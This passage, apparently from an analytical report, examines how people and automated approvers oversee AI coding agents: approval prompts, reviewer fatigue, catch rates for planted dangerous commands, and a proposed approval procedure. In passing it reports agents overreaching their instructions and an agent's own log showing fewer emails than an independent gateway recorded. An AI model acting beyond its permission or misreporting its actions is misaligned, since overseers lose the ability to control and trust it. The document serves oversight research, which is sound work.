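People seem to treat plans differently from individual permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. This is evidence that users engage more with plans, but not that they catch more harmful actions. A user may reject a plan because it is slow or uses an unwanted library, and nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans were harmful.

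Plan approval also has a known weakness, because developers tend to treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. Approving a plan protects against later departures only if the harness compares each action with the plan. Plans are most useful against harm that builds up over many steps, such as the vending machine's discounts, and for stating the limits that Yang and colleagues found missing.

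### Judging before seeing the machine's view

Asking for the reviewer's own judgment first might restore some of the thinking that is lost when the agent chooses the action. The best evidence comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which used existing data to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer.

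This approach was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, across ten datasets and more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

On average, the procedure was more accurate than giving advice because the AI was right 77% of the time. In those cases the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate, but when the AI was wrong it was 11.9 points less accurate. That is a problem for approval steps, which exist for the cases where the AI is wrong.

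Applying the procedure directly to an agent's requests would do harm. The agent's request already counts as a vote to go ahead, so one reviewer's approval would be enough to allow the action, while a refusal would go to a second reviewer. If each reviewer independently refuses 60% of harmful requests, both refuse only 36% of them.

Pairing a reviewer with a monitoring program that reaches its own verdict works better. Suppose the program refuses 80% of harmful requests and each reviewer refuses 60%, all independently. If a second reviewer breaks ties between the program and the first reviewer, the procedure stops 74% of harmful requests, fewer than the program alone. If a refusal by either the program or the first reviewer blocks the action, the procedure stops 92%. Real catch rates would be lower because people and programs tend to miss some of the same cases. This second rule would also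 block harmless requests that either one refuses.

The reviewer should therefore record a view before seeing the program's verdict, and either the reviewer or the program should be able to block the action. Recording a view takes time, so this suits a few important requests a day better than 120 an hour.

### Rotation and breaks

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted work. They cite earlier research for these measures but do not test them on people who oversee agents. Breaks restored accuracy in Mackworth's clock test, but that task was much simpler than deciding whether to approve an agent's command.

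An experiment by Anthropic suggests how quickly attention to approval prompts declines. It is closer to daily work than studies in which half the requests are harmful. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which could not take effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

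Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 120 requests an hour, the engineer would reach 50 prompts in 25 minutes.

The decline is a reason to rotate reviewers often, but even if every reviewer were as fresh as the testers at the start, they would still miss about 83% of these commands. Rotation can also reduce reviewers' awareness, because a reviewer who has just arrived does not know what the agent did in the past hour.

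Misses this obvious suggest that the testers were not paying attention, but they were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences than an engineer would.

### Replacing the reviewer with an automated approver

In test results Anthropic published earlier in 2026, its automated approver for Claude Code blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached.

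A 17% miss rate on 52 actions means that nine were missed. The 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate is 9% to 30%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 70% to 91%. The table lists this result alongside others.

| Approver | Test | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated approver | 52 real overreaching actions, 10,000 ordinary ones | 83% | 0.4% |
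| Claude Code's approver, tested by Yang and colleagues | Actions following vague instructions | 46% | 37% |
| Volunteers with a conventional prompt | Half of requests harmful | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Volunteers with the ledger | Half of requests harmful | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan's case-by-case group | Seven of 18 actions overreached | 59.7% | 5.9% |

These figures aren't a fair comparison of people and machines, because each test used different actions. Anthropic's 52 cases exclude any harm that nobody noticed, while the volunteers judged violations that researchers had designed. The first two rows show how much the test matters. Both are for Claude Code's automated approver, though with different underlying models, and its catch rate is 83% in one and 46% in the other.

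Anthropic has since given the automated approver the same 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers saw. The approver blocked 937, or 89%, with a 95% interval of 87% to 91%, compared with 12% to 16% for the testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

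This is strong evidence that an automated approver catches more of these commands than people clicking through prompts. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, since the testers had little at stake. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how often the approver or the testers in this experiment refused commands they should have allowed.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated approver. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

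An independent recorder of the agent's actions can also block violations itself instead of informing a reviewer. When Hossain and colleagues used theirs this way, the share of attacks that caused a prohibited effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. Their software needs a clear statement of what the user prohibits. The approvers in the study by Yang and colleagues lacked such a statement.

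Anthropic introduced the approver with a warning that it was not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August the company made it the default for most Claude Code plans, but still recommended that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves. This advice is sensible as long as the review is careful, and the team has to test whether it is.

### Whether to keep an approval that is nominal

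If the repairs fail and approval remains nominal, some people would still keep the prompt because they see little downside and think it might help, while critics argue that it does damage.

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people mostly cannot do what oversight policies ask of them. As a result, Green argues, such policies legitimise faulty systems by giving a false sense of security and letting agencies and vendors pass the blame to front-line staff. Green therefore proposes that agencies submit for public approval their evidence that the oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

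*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses case studies of accidents to describe how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls a similar arrangement "fictional human oversight" and recommends explicit tests of the reviewer's power.

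The argument for keeping a person in the approval step is that it preserves accountability, a record and a chance to refuse. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable.

The measurements only partly support Green's first claim. The testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands fit it well, but volunteers with the ledger and Yan's case-by-case group both refused most harmful requests and few harmless ones. So people can review an agent's actions under good conditions, at least for 20 minutes.

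There is less evidence for the claims about legitimacy and blame. Catch rates can't show whether an approval step leads a company to deploy a riskier agent, and case studies show that blame can shift but not how often. One result supports the idea of false security. Yan's participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, although the rules let through considerably more overreach.

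The chance that a reviewer will refuse a dangerous command is real but can be tiny. If reviewers refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of ordinary ones, approval removes about 11% of the risk. At the 5% catch rate after 50 prompts, it removes about 2%. These estimates are rough because they combine data from testers and ordinary users. A person may add even less when an automated approver already checks each command, as the six extra commands out of 1,053 suggest.

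*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents often record their own approvals. Unless an independent system also records them, an auditor cannot tell a real approval from one that no person gave. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's log lists three emails while an independent gateway shows four. A team can log actions independently without asking anyone to approve them, so this problem justifies better logging but doesn't justify keeping a nominal approval step.

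Accountability is the most interesting part of the defence because researchers have tested a version of it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions to choose from, and they could also reject all the options. The last situation always ended in a crash.

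In a study about an imaginary drone crash, people with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, and there was no detectable difference among those three groups. People with one action also felt they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. Having one action to accept or reject is much like facing an approval prompt, so the result counts against the idea that a yes-or-no prompt is enough to make someone feel answerable for what follows. It does not settle who is responsible, because the study measured feelings of responsibility.

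There is also little legal reason to keep the prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight is a control the organisation must provide, and that the organisation remains accountable under data protection law after a reviewer approves. The book adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews its actions. A company that keeps a nominal approval to shift liability is relying on an untested argument.

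Once a team has shown that approval is nominal, the critics have the better case. The remaining arguments for keeping the step rely either on benefits that other controls provide or on the reviewer sometimes noticing harm, in which case the approval is not entirely nominal. If approval removes even 10% of the risk of an irreversible disaster, it may be worth keeping, provided that the team reports that figure and does not treat the reviewer's sign-off as proof that the action was safe.

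### A decision procedure for the six agents

The engineer receives 960 requests a day. Suppose 700 are edits, tests and builds that the team can undo, 252 run unfamiliar code or reach outside the project, and eight would do something irreversible.

1. **Identify the fault.** The conventional prompt lacks evidence, and the ledger takes more time than the engineer has. The team fixes these two faults before it looks at attention.

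2. **State the limits.** Each task begins with a sentence on which files, tables and recipients the agent may use. The team adds a few rules that decide matters in advance, and avoids "ask" for anything it can settle now.

3. **Remove approval where the team can undo the action.** The 700 edits, tests and builds run in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. The engineer reviews the combined changes before they leave it.

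4. **Give the middle group to an automated approver.** It judges the 252 requests using the stated limits and a trial run. The agent looks for another way after a refusal, and a person sees only the cases that remain stuck. If that is 5%, the engineer gets about 13 a day.

5. **Reserve the person for what is left.** With the eight irreversible actions, the engineer now has 21 requests a day. At two minutes each, they take 42 minutes, or 9% of the working day. The engineer records a view before seeing the automated verdict, and a refusal by either one stops the action.

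6. **Test the new step.** The team sets a pass mark first, such as refusing at least 80 of 100 planted harmful requests and no more than 10 of their 100 harmless twins. A reviewer who just passes has a catch rate between 71% and 87% and removes about 78% of the risk. At four pairs a day, the test takes 25 working days. Harm will seem much more common than it is, so the result is an upper limit. The team also tests the automated approver on its own planted requests, because published catch rates may not carry over.

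7. **Remove the step if it fails again after one repair.** The agent then loses permission to take the eight irreversible actions. It can prepare them, but the engineer works out what is needed and carries it out by hand, which also keeps the skill in use. If a law or contract still requires a person's approval, the team keeps the prompt but counts its contribution to safety as zero.
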